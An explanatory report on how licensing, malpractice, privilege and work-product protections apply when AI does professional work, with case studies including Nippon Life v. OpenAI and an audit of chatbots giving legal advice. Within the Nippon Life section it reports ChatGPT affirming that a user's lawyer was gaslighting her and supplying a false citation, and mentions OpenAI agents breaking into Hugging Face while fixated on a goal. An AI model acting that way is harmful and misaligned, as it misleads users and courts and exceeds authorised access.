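# How legal protections change when AI does the work of licensed professionals

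## How the law ties protections to a licensed person

A licensed profession, such as law, medicine, engineering or auditing, is one that people may practise only with permission from the state or from a professional body that the state has put in charge. In the United States, around a fifth of jobs need formal certification, according to policy analyst Will Rinehart's *Human-by-Law* (2026). The National Conference of State Legislatures puts the share of jobs that require an occupational licence at about one in four, a figure cited in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*.

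Licensing controls who may practise a profession and also protects clients. Someone who hires a lawyer gets confidentiality for discussions with that lawyer, a right to competent and loyal work, and a person whose signature a court will accept. Legislatures and judges developed these protections for work done by humans, and some no longer apply when an AI system does it.

A missed filing deadline illustrates the differences. A woman hurt in a car crash hires a lawyer to sue the other driver in a state that gives her, say, two years to file. The lawyer enters the wrong date in a calendar and files a week late, so the court throws the claim out. What can she do?

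### Permission, secrecy, duties and formal acts

A licence is permission to do work that the state forbids to everyone else. Lawyers must show a minimum of competence and good character to get one, and must obey professional rules to keep it. Doing this work without a licence is called unauthorised practice. The penalties include jail, fines and orders to stop, according to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), which tested chatbots against 65 court decisions on the subject. The licence mainly protects the public, since few people can judge a lawyer's skill before hiring one. The crash victim can use it only indirectly, by complaining to the state bar, which may suspend the lawyer or order restitution but cannot revive her lawsuit.

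How much the public gains from licensing is disputed. Lawyers start more of the complaints about unauthorised practice than consumers do, as Escher and colleagues acknowledge, and most enforcement officials report few serious injuries to consumers a year. This fits the suspicion that the ban on unauthorised practice also shelters lawyers from competition.

The law protects secrecy in two ways. Attorney–client privilege keeps confidential communications between client and lawyer out of evidence if they were made to obtain legal advice. The work-product rule covers material that one side prepares for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on a witness, which the opponent generally cannot demand to see. Both rules protect the client directly and the courts indirectly, because a client who fears exposure holds back facts that the lawyer needs. If the crash victim had emailed her lawyer that she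 glanced at her phone just before the collision, the other driver could not have obtained the email. If she now sues the lawyer, she normally gives up the privilege for the conversations in dispute.

A client's real remedy comes from the duties a professional owes. A professional must work with the level of skill and caution that the law expects, known as the standard of care, and one who falls below it and causes harm is liable for malpractice. A fiduciary duty requires someone entrusted with another's interests to put those interests first. The duty exists because one party knows much more than the other. A patient cannot check most of what a doctor recommends, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) uses that relationship to show why the law demands loyalty from the party who could exploit the other.

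ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from a law firm, distinguishes the duty of care, which a lawyer may breach by missing a filing deadline, from the duty of loyalty, which a lawyer may breach by concealing a conflict of interest. The crash victim whose lawyer missed the deadline therefore has a malpractice claim. A wrong date in a calendar is a clear lapse, but she must also show that her original claim would have succeeded. If the lawyer hid the mistake to keep collecting fees, the duty of loyalty is also at issue. Her claim can also reach the lawyer's firm through vicarious liability, which makes an employer or principal (in agency law, the person an agent acts for) liable for wrongs done by those who act for it.

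Formal acts have legal effect only if the right person performs them. A lawyer signs a client's court papers, a doctor signs a prescription, and an auditor signs the opinion on a company's accounts. These signatures mostly serve people outside the professional relationship, such as the judge, the pharmacist and the investor. In US federal court, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who did not. This primarily protects the court and the opposing party. The signature helps the crash victim mainly as evidence of who took responsibility for the late filing.

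Signatures and licences belong to a wider family of rules that keep certain acts for humans. Rinehart sorts the family by what the law fixes:

- Who may act. A machine cannot qualify for an occupational licence, so this is the strongest exclusion. A federal court upheld a North Carolina restriction that treats the maps and models drone operators make as surveying, which needs a licence.
- Whether humans must be involved. US freight trains must carry a crew of two, where European countries have gone down to one.
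- Who decides. An AI system may summarise all the evidence, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
- Who controls the machine. Commercial aircraft must have a pilot and a copilot, even when automated systems do most of the flying.
- Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers must certify regulatory filings, and broker-dealers must supervise their trading algorithms.

Seven US states passed laws in the past year that require human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement. Some rules requiring human involvement guard against error, while others look more like protection for jobs, such as Rhode Island's requirement that grocery stores staff one checkout for every three self-checkouts. The law professor Orly Lobel argues in *Automation Rights* (2024) that lawmakers are most eager to require a human in the loop where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence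 that automation works well in health care, transport and finance. Her objection is stronger against a rule that merely requires a person to be present than against one that gives the injured party someone to sue, because a more accurate machine still makes some mistakes and someone has to bear the losses.

### Where the licensed person stands

Professionals already use AI in their daily work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that early in the year 72% of US physicians used AI for at least one task in their practice. They most often used it to summarise research and standards of care (39%), and 17% used it to assist diagnosis. In an international survey of working chartered accountants, 83% used AI at least weekly, according to Business Quarter's *Accountants embrace AI as training lags* (2026). Among financial-advice professionals,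 41% use AI, according to Professional Adviser's *Advice professionals using AI up 46% since 2025* (2026). AI systems can also carry out whole assignments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of end-to-end professional work in 55 fields, including some legal tasks, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Whether a client keeps her protections depends mostly on who stands between her and the machine. Three arrangements cover the ground.

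In supervised use, a licensed professional uses the AI and answers for the result. Suppose the crash victim's law firm relies on an AI tool to compute filing dates, and the tool gets hers wrong. Her legal position barely changes, because the lawyer still owes her competent work, the firm still answers for the lawyer's work, and her emails stay privileged to the same extent as before if the firm handles them properly. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) traces AI errors to duties that US lawyers already have under the American Bar Association's model rules: competence, diligence, honesty towards the court and supervision of assistants. Lawyers can't escape these duties by blaming an assistant. One senior lawyer in Massachusetts blamed "interns" for invented, AI-generated citations, which amounted to admitting a failure to supervise. The firm may have its own claim against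 the toolmaker under product liability, which makes a maker or seller liable for harm that a defective product causes, but the client doesn't have to wait for the outcome of that claim.

In direct use, a layperson uses the AI with no professional involved. The crash victim asks a chatbot how long she has, gets a wrong answer and files her own claim too late. Courts generally hold people who represent themselves to the same deadlines as everyone else, so she bears the consequences of the mistake. No bar authority can discipline anyone for incompetence. No lawyer took her on as a client, so nobody owes her a lawyer's duty of care, and the usual basis for privilege is missing. Escher and colleagues write that none of the profession's safeguards applies when a nonlawyer does the work. She can claim only what general law, such as consumer protection or product liability, allows her to claim from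 the developer (the company that built the AI model) or the deployer (the person or organisation that put it to work).

This situation is no longer rare. Filings by people without lawyers in US federal civil courts have risen more than 50% above earlier averages since the release of ChatGPT. Escher and colleagues ran situations from their 65 court decisions through 23 chatbot models released between 2023 and 2026, and 58.4% of the responses gave legal advice on the user's own situation rather than general legal information. That figure is approximate because a language model labelled the responses and agreed only moderately with the two human annotators. Labelling error alone probably doesn't explain the differences between models, which ranged from 20.3% to 88.5%.

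The same audit found problems with confidentiality as well as competence. An immigration lawyer who reviewed transcripts objected that a chatbot had asked the user about visa overstays, arrests and past removals. A lawyer needs such facts too but must keep them confidential. The chatbot's user had no comparable assurance and might have been disclosing facts that could get someone deported.

In independent operation, the AI completes the task and nobody reviews the result before it takes effect. This is usually done with an AI agent, a system that produces text but can also act on someone's behalf, such as by filing, buying or sending things. An agent might compute the crash victim's deadline, draft her complaint and file it a week late. If a law firm runs the agent, she can still sue the firm, and its lawyers keep their duties even if they choose not to check the agent's work. If a software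 company with no lawyers runs it, she has only the general remedies that apply in direct use, even though she may have believed that she had hired the equivalent of a lawyer.

Supervised use can easily become independent operation without anyone noticing. ZwillGen describes an adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 AI-managed accounts but exercises almost no judgment over any one decision. In practice nobody reviews the decisions, and the client's claim to a professional's loyalty rests on a person who never considered her case. Product liability is a poor replacement for that claim, since a product can be safe, work as its maker intended and still favour the maker's interests over the user's.

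AI agents also make responsibility harder to trace. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that liability rules assume a harmful act can be traced to a human, an assumption that is less reliable when an agent chooses its own steps toward a human's goal. Better software records solve only part of the problem. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the technical protocols that now identify AI agents can show that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted it legal authority. At worst, the result is an accountability gap, a harm for which no person or organisation both owed the duty that was broken and can be made to answer for it.

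### Governing AI advice through the old rules

The law professor Claudia Haupt argued in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (2019) that lawmakers should start with the existing framework for professional advice when they regulate AI advice. A client or patient lacks knowledge that she needs for an important decision, and licensing, malpractice liability, fiduciary duties and professional ethics all exist to make sure that the advice she gets is good. Her need is the same whether a human or a machine produces the advice. Haupt would therefore regulate the human relationship that the AI enters and treat the technology itself as secondary.

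Haupt argues that licensing fits supervised use well enough because the supervising professional already holds a licence, though one who does not understand the technology is not qualified to supervise it. Where AI gives advice without supervision, she would require the system itself to be licensed before anyone uses it. Professionals' ordinary fiduciary duties carry over, so no special digital version is needed. Malpractice law can adapt as it has to earlier technologies, although its standard becomes awkward to apply once a machine diagnoses better than doctors do, and product liability may suit fully autonomous systems better. In her view, free-speech law is no obstacle, because the US First Amendment does not shield human professionals from liability for bad advice either.

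Professional discipline fits AI systems badly. The threat of losing a licence makes a lawyer check deadlines, but a machine-learning system is unlikely to change its behaviour because a bar committee might sanction it. A regulator could pursue the programmers instead, but that makes less sense the more independently the system operates.

Haupt's argument holds up well when a licensed professional supervises the AI. In 2019, AI did not usually give advice on its own, so she could argue that licensing the supervisors was enough for the time being. People now get advice directly from AI. For unsupervised systems, Haupt proposed licensing the machine itself, which would require an authority to grant the licence, a test to base it on and someone to owe the duties that come with it. The existing framework provides these only for humans.

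In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, the computer scientist Lauri Lovén (2026) accepts that a patient still needs a licensed physician to prescribe, a litigant still needs a licensed attorney to appear, and a bridge still needs a licensed engineer to sign off on it. But Lovén argues that AI increasingly supplies the substance of these acts, and that licensing rules have no terms for what a credential asserts when the substance did not come from the person who holds it.

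The gap is real but narrower than it sounds. Signing a document has never meant that the signer wrote all of it. Senior lawyers sign what junior lawyers draft, and the supervision rules hold them responsible for it. The signature on the crash victim's complaint can be read to mean that a lawyer checked the filing and stands behind it. That is enough for her, because anyone can check a date in a minute. Lovén's point applies when checking the work takes rare skill. A radiologist who signs a model's reading of a scan, but could not have reached that reading unaided, is vouching for a judgment that no licensing exam tested.

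Lovén suggests narrower credentials for particular ways of working with AI, credentials that make the holder strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for any AI output they sign, and audits that certify the workflow. Aviation already uses narrower credentials, since pilots need a type rating for certain aircraft on top of the general certificate. Nobody has yet systematically applied the idea to medicine, law, engineering or accountancy.

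## Finding out whether an AI may do the work

Anyone who wants to use an AI for professional work, or has to judge whether someone else did so soundly, should first check whether the law reserves the task for licence holders. If it does, and no licence holder takes responsibility for the AI's work, offering the service may be illegal however good the results are. Companies that offer an AI directly to the public face this problem, but law firms that use AI tools seldom do, because the supervising lawyer's licence covers the work.

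### General information and personal advice

Each US state writes its own rules on unauthorised practice, though most share the core rule that Escher and colleagues describe. Anyone may provide general legal information, but only a lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. Suppose the crash victim asks a chatbot about deadlines. If it replies that people in her state have two years to sue after an accident, it has given general information. If it asks when the crash happened, works out her last day to file and drafts the complaint, it has done work that courts reserve for lawyers.

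The same question can get either kind of answer. Escher and colleagues compare how different generations of OpenAI's models replied to a worker who had shouted "I resign" at a manager and walked out. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo opened with a reminder that it was not a lawyer and described what resigning usually means. In 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro assumed that the worker lived in California and predicted how this employer would probably treat the outburst.

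States define the practice of law broadly. In Illinois, courts include drafting court papers and legal documents, and advising clients on legal matters even if the adviser never enters a courtroom. In Texas, it includes "any service requiring the use of legal skill or knowledge", according to TexasLawHelp's *Limits on Non-Lawyer Help in Court Cases*. These rules exempt people who represent themselves, but not people who help them. Read literally, such definitions could cover a lot of software, and a Texas committee tried to apply one to software in the 1990s.

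### The Quicken Family Lawyer ruling

Quicken Family Lawyer was a consumer program that produced wills, agreements and other legal documents. According to a study guide, PastPaperHero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc*, it asked the user questions, selected a form based on the answers and filled it in. On first use it displayed a notice advising people to consult a lawyer. The Texas Supreme Court's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee sued the publisher, Parsons Technology, and in January 1999 federal judge Barefoot Sanders ruled that selling the program amounted to practising law and barred its sale in Texas.

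The program went further than a book of blank forms because it chose the form and adapted it to the user. According to Casebriefs, another study guide, the ruling means that even advising someone whether to file a form takes legal skill. Parsons argued that practising law requires some personal contact between adviser and client, and that the First Amendment protected the program as speech. Sanders rejected both arguments.

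The committee's Dallas branch had also begun to investigate Nolo Press, a California publisher of legal self-help products, and Nolo had gone to court in response, according to *HB 1507*, an analysis the House Research Organization wrote for Texas legislators. Later in 1999 the legislature amended the statute so that the practice of law no longer includes making or selling books, forms or computer software, as long as the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, then threw out the injunction in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc* (1999).

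The amendment makes legality in Texas depend largely on a warning label, which doesn't improve the advice. It probably helps chatbot companies, since their software can easily display a notice. Someone could still argue that the exemption doesn't protect them, because it covers making, distributing and selling products, while a chatbot company runs a continuing service that answers new questions. In states without such an exemption, people can still use the reasoning in Quicken against an AI developer.

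### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America is now testing these rules against a general-purpose chatbot. Graciela Dela Torre had long-term disability cover through her employer, and Nippon Life stopped her benefits in November 2021. She sued, then settled in January 2024. Nippon Life paid her, she released all her claims, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he said she couldn't.

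The rest is the insurer's version, from the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed in the Northern District of Illinois in March. Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and got the answer that he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion, drafted with ChatGPT, to reopen the case, arguing that they had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The judge refused, finding that she merely had second thoughts about the settlement.

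She filed 21 more motions in the old case. She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit and filed 44 motions and similar papers in it, as well as 14 requests that the court accept certain facts as established. One filing cited a decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, but Nippon Life's lawyers found only unrelated cases at that citation. When they asked ChatGPT about the decision, it gave them a summary and the same false citation.

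Nippon Life wants $10 million in punitive damages plus its costs, which it puts at about $300,000. It claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court process, and practised law without a licence. The rule against unlicensed practice exists mainly to protect clients, but here Nippon Life, the opponent of the person who received the advice, is using it to protect itself. Dela Torre would gain nothing if Nippon Life won, and the first order it requests would stop OpenAI from giving her any more legal help.

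*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes two Illinois statutes on who may practise law. The Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, provides that "no person" may practise law without a licence and treats violations as contempt of court. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. The 1917 act is the obvious fit for a company that runs a chatbot, but Nippon Life pleaded only the Attorney Act.

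That choice gave OpenAI its main defence. In May 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, and has no legal skill to apply, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, that the judge in her own cases could deal with any bad arguments, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

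The personhood argument is weaker when the defendant is a corporation, which is a person for most legal purposes. Nippon Life sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT. Of the experts quoted by Thomson Reuters, one says AI can't commit unauthorised practice because it isn't a person, and another replies that the corporation behind it is. The Texas committee also sued a corporation, and Sanders treated the sale of its software as the practice of law.

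The argument about skill has a similar weakness. Definitions like the Texas one depend on what skill a service requires, and a provider's own lack of skill has never been a defence, since the ban is mainly meant to protect the public from unskilled advisers.

OpenAI has a stronger argument when it points to Dela Torre's right to represent herself. She decided to sue and filed the papers, much as she might have done with a word processor and a form book. Kalish replies that a friend without a licence who advised her and drafted her motions would plainly have broken the law, because the exemption for people who represent themselves covers nobody else. Much therefore depends on whether a chatbot that drafts a motion from a user's own facts is more like the form book or the friend. The Quicken ruling supports the comparison with the friend.

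Nippon Life's other two claims also require proof of what OpenAI knew and intended. The insurer reasons that OpenAI knew of the settlement because Dela Torre described it in her chats and OpenAI monitors chats. That argument is weak unless a court will treat text on a company's servers as something the company knows. OpenAI contends that ChatGPT predicts likely words and can't have the knowledge or intent that these claims need. Nippon Life answers that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and that OpenAI itself showed the intent in how it trained the model.

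It has also filed OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and referred to what they knew. The report concerns different systems doing a different task, so it shows little about ChatGPT's exchanges with Dela Torre in early 2025, but it makes it awkward for OpenAI to argue that no such system could have knowledge or intent.

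Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the case as essentially about product liability. On that view, the interesting claims are interference and abuse of process, because a court can decide them without holding that an AI can practise law.

The case was still pending in October 2026. If the court rules for OpenAI on the word "person," the 1917 act would remain untested, and another plaintiff could sue under that statute, which fits better. The Illinois Supreme Court would not have to follow a ruling for Nippon Life, because it would come from a federal trial judge interpreting Illinois law.

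### How often chatbots cross the boundary

Dela Torre's experience is one rather extreme case. To find out how common such help is, Escher and colleagues built UPLBench, the set of tests that produced the 58.4% figure for responses that gave legal advice. It draws on 65 decisions from 33 state and federal courts, covering immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law, where bad advice can do lasting damage.

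One case came from Ohio, where a foreclosure company had drafted a court paper for a couple who were behind on their mortgage and told them to file it themselves. The company agreed to a court order that barred it from such work and made it refund the couple's $995 fee. UPLBench turns the couple's situation into a first-person message asking which documents to file. The user then asks for help writing them, and finally for legal authorities to cite. Each request has its own marking guide, based on the judge's reasoning. Explaining how foreclosure works and what defences exist in general counts as information, while naming the document that the couple should file counts as advice.

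The researchers changed names, dates and sums so that the models couldn't simply recall the cases. They ran every conversation on each model three times with the user's state and three times without it. Each run produced three replies, for a total of 26,910.

An AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, labelled them. To check its work, two of the researchers independently labelled 102 responses. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two researchers reached 0.78 with each other, while the model reached 0.62 with one and 0.59 with the other. Even people with legal training disagree about where this boundary lies, and the model disagrees with them more often than they disagree with each other.

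Newer models gave legal advice more often, and the trend is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0038). The cause is less clear, because all the models from before October 2025 were ones that anyone can download, many of them small, while the companies' commercial models appear only after that date. Part of the rise may reflect this change in the kind of model tested, or weak models' inability to apply the law to a person's facts. Of the 23 models, 21 also gave advice more often when users named their state, typically by about four percentage points.

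Company policy seems to matter as well. In 2023 Anthropic published principles telling its Claude models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. In the 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude to a brilliant friend with the knowledge of a doctor, lawyer and financial adviser. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Its rate was higher in 60 of the 65 cases.

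The timing fits the change in policy. But Haiku was Anthropic's default free model and Fable was its top paid one, and Escher and colleagues accept that the two probably also differ in size and design. A comparison of two models that differed only in the principles Anthropic trained them on would be more convincing.

The responses suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation 81.0% of the time, but did so in strong terms only 61.5% of the time. Newer models made such referrals less often, but that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The drop within conversations is much clearer. Referrals fell between the first reply and the second for 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 percentage points. A user who keeps asking for help, as Dela Torre did for months, may therefore see fewer reminders to consult a lawyer as the work gets more specific.

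Four practising lawyers each reviewed ten conversations to judge the quality of the advice. Their main complaint was about questions the chatbots failed to ask. The chatbots didn't ask people hurt in car accidents about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only broken bones. When homeowners asked how to stop a forced sale, the chatbots suggested options such as bankruptcy. A foreclosure lawyer would first have examined the owners' finances and asked whether they'd do better to gain time and sell the house themselves.

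One model recommended threatening to report an insurer to the regulator, which the reviewing lawyer thought might count as extortion. But the reviewers praised the chatbots for encouraging people to seek help and listing places to find it.

The review was small and left out bankruptcy and family law. The lawyers could see the researchers' own labels as they worked, and they judged the chatbots against competent lawyers. For a homeowner who can't afford a lawyer, the relevant comparison is with what she could have done alone, which the study didn't measure.

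The 58.4% figure doesn't show how often ordinary conversations end in legal advice, because the researchers wrote their questions to invite the kind of help that courts had forbidden. The marking was also strict, counting any response that contained a single sentence of advice or a template for a court paper. The researchers told the labelling model to ignore disclaimers, although in Texas a clear disclaimer can take software outside the definition of practising law. They acknowledge that courts may not apply their reasoning about people to software. They tested commercial models through the interfaces that programmers use, and the consumer apps may have extra safeguards.

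Despite these caveats, the audit shows that chatbots routinely do things for which courts have penalised human advisers. It can't establish how many of those responses were illegal.

### Medicine and therapy

Courts are now facing the same problem in medicine. In October 2026 the parents of a young woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor is also suing the company over advice that he says led him to put off medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

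Both cases fit the purpose of licensing better than Nippon Life's does, because the people suing either relied on the advice themselves or are family of someone who did. A schedule for tapering one patient's drug is also hard to present as general information. Even if the parents in the epilepsy case proved that the chatbot did a doctor's job, they would still have to connect the schedule to their daughter's death.

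Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. They must review any treatment plan it drafts.

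The Illinois act is stricter than the rules for lawyers. A lawyer may generally use AI on a client's case if she supervises it, but a chatbot may not counsel patients in Illinois even under a therapist's supervision. The act names AI and covers companies as well as individuals, so OpenAI couldn't avoid it by arguing that a chatbot isn't a person. But it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that never describes itself as a therapist, even when a distressed user treats it as one.

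Other rules forbid AI from passing as a licensed professional. Since January 2026, California has barred AI developers and deployers from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing health care. A New York bill would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and give affected users a right to sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Such rules are easy to apply because anyone can read what the chatbot claimed to be, but they don't protect someone who knew she was talking to software and followed its advice anyway. Utah, by contrast, has relaxed licensing rules for a trial of AI prescription renewals.

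### Licensing the firm behind the AI

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most lawyers in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The AI drafts the letters and court documents and guides the client through the process. The authorisation covers the firm, not the software, and named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces.

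Before approving the firm, the regulator wanted to know how it would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The AI system doesn't propose case law, because language models are known to invent citations, and it takes no step without the client's approval. A client with a complaint can pursue a regulated firm that is required to carry insurance.

The comparison with Illinois isn't exact, because English law reserves less work for licensed professionals. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of activities, including the conduct of litigation, and lets anyone give most legal advice. ChatGPT can advise a user in London about her contract without breaking any rule on unauthorised practice, but she would have no solicitor to hold responsible. Garfield's clients are better protected because the firm has accepted a solicitor's obligations.

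Claudia Haupt's 2019 proposal to license unsupervised AI systems themselves raised the question of who would owe the duties that come with a licence. Garfield's arrangement is one way to avoid that problem, because a firm holds the licence and the AI does most of its work. The arrangement is easiest to copy where the work is narrow and repetitive, as with small debt claims. It also depends on the firm's solicitors actually checking some of the AI's work. If they stopped, clients could still sue the firm, but they would no longer have the assurance that someone competent was checking.

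### Access to help and the loss of remedies

The main argument for letting unlicensed AI give advice is that many people can't afford a lawyer. One contributor quoted by Thomson Reuters asks whether the tools are "better than the absolute nothing" that people now have. Some reformers would exempt AI tools from the unauthorised-practice rules outright, while others would exempt only tools that have been certified or vetted. There is clearly demand, since two studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers.

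It is unclear whether those people end up better off. Escher and colleagues point to evidence that litigants who draft court papers with AI have worse results. That alone does little to prove that AI is the cause, since people with weak cases may be less likely to find a lawyer and more likely to use a chatbot. Escher and colleagues see more promise in narrow tools with a simple goal, such as clearing old criminal records.

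Dela Torre's case doesn't fit the argument that chatbots widen access to legal help, because she already had a lawyer. The judge's ruling suggests his advice was sound, but according to Nippon Life, ChatGPT helped persuade her to fire him. Rules that widen access for people without a lawyer should also account for people who have one and stop listening to his or her advice. A general exemption for chatbots would treat both groups alike.

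Anyone who relies on an unlicensed provider, like the crash victim who asked a chatbot for her deadline, has no malpractice claim and no bar authority to complain to. Nobody has tested the provider's competence or character, and no professional rules govern how it handles clients' money. OpenAI's terms add another obstacle, since users agree not to rely on the output in place of professional advice.

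The unauthorised-practice rules restore little of this protection to the user. They penalise the provider, and the user only sometimes gets money back, as the Ohio couple did. The rules can't undo a missed immigration deadline. Someone deciding whether to offer an AI service can reduce the legal risk by keeping to general information or by checking for an exemption like the one in Texas. Neither step gives the user anyone to hold responsible, unlike hiring a licensed professional or a firm like Garfield.

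## Keeping a layperson's AI conversations out of court

Chatbots keep a written record of what people tell them. Suppose the crash victim, before hiring anyone, asks ChatGPT whether she can sue, and mentions that she glanced at her phone just before the collision. The other driver's lawyers can demand the chat from her in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material, or subpoena OpenAI for it. A growing number of Americans have seen their private chatbot conversations made public in court, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026).

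She could try to block the request with attorney–client privilege or the work-product rule. The two have separate tests, and the 2026 rulings on AI conflict much less than they seem to when each test is considered separately, as National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas* points out.

### Two tests for one chat log

The federal appeals court in New York applies attorney–client privilege to a communication only if it was between client and attorney, the client meant it to be confidential and it stayed so, and its purpose was legal advice. Judges read these conditions narrowly because privilege keeps relevant evidence out of court.

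The work product rule, Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, protects material that a party or the party's representative prepares, or has someone else prepare, for a current or expected lawsuit. It therefore covers what a party prepares herself as well as what her lawyer prepares. The Supreme Court created the protection in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) with lawyers in mind, and some courts refused it to everyone else until a 1970 amendment extended it to parties, as the federal magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) recounts in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*.

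Sharing a privileged communication with any outsider usually ends the privilege, but work product generally stays protected unless it reaches the opponent or the disclosure makes that substantially more likely. Work product protection is weaker in that an opponent can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent. Even then, the judge must protect the opinions and legal theories of the party's lawyer or other representative.

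### A defendant's reports to himself

In October 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Earlier that year, after he received a grand jury subpoena and it was clear that he was a target, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

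His lawyers argued that both protections applied. They said he had typed in information he had learned from them, had made the documents in order to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them. But they conceded that they hadn't told him to use Claude.

In *United States v. Bradley Heppner*, federal judge Rakoff (2026) ruled against Heppner on both claims. Rakoff knew of no earlier decision on the question. The privilege claim failed at once because Claude isn't an attorney, and discussing the law with a non-attorney isn't privileged. Courts have sometimes protected people who reasonably mistook an impostor for a lawyer, but few chatbot users could claim to have made that mistake.

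He also thought the conversations weren't confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, the company collects users' prompts and Claude's replies, uses them for training, and may disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena.

Rakoff thought purpose was a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he wanted material for a conversation with them. Since they hadn't told him to use Claude, Rakoff asked whether Heppner was seeking legal advice from Claude itself, and decided that he wasn't, because Claude disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer and recommended that they consult one.

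This is the weakest part of the opinion. A general disclaimer is poor evidence of what happened in 31 documents that set out a defence strategy, and the audit by Escher and colleagues found that chatbots readily apply the law to a user's own situation. But Heppner would have lost anyway, because advice from a non-lawyer isn't privileged.

Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't help Heppner, because handing a lawyer something unprivileged doesn't make it privileged. Rakoff added in a footnote that even if some of what Heppner typed had come from his lawyers and was privileged, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This footnote is probably the most worrying part of the opinion for clients, because a client who pastes her lawyer's email into a chatbot to have it explained may expose the email as well as the chat.

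Rakoff assumed that Heppner had made the documents in anticipation of litigation, but still denied them work-product protection. No lawyer had prepared them or asked for them, and they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. He thought the doctrine was meant to protect a lawyer's thinking, so he declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a civil case in which a magistrate judge of the same court had protected a party's own communications without requiring that a lawyer direct them.

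Heppner also relied on a criminal procedure rule that shields documents "made by the defendant". Rakoff found that the rule limits only what a defendant must hand over in pretrial discovery, and the FBI had taken these documents with a search warrant.

The work-product ruling has drawn more surprise than the privilege ruling, for instance in McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026). It has little to do with AI. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* interprets it to mean that material a client creates without a lawyer's direction isn't work product, whether the client writes it by hand or generates it with AI.

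### Litigants without a lawyer

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, 10 February 2026, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result on work product. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, without a lawyer. The company demanded everything concerning her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, arguing that she had given up any protection by using ChatGPT.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) refused. Quoting Rule 26(b)(3) with the word "party" emphasized, he held that Warner could claim work-product protection even though she had no lawyer. He found that using ChatGPT didn't waive that protection, because waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one, and AI programs are "tools, not persons". He also adopted Warner's argument that accepting the company's theory would eliminate work-product protection in almost every modern drafting environment.

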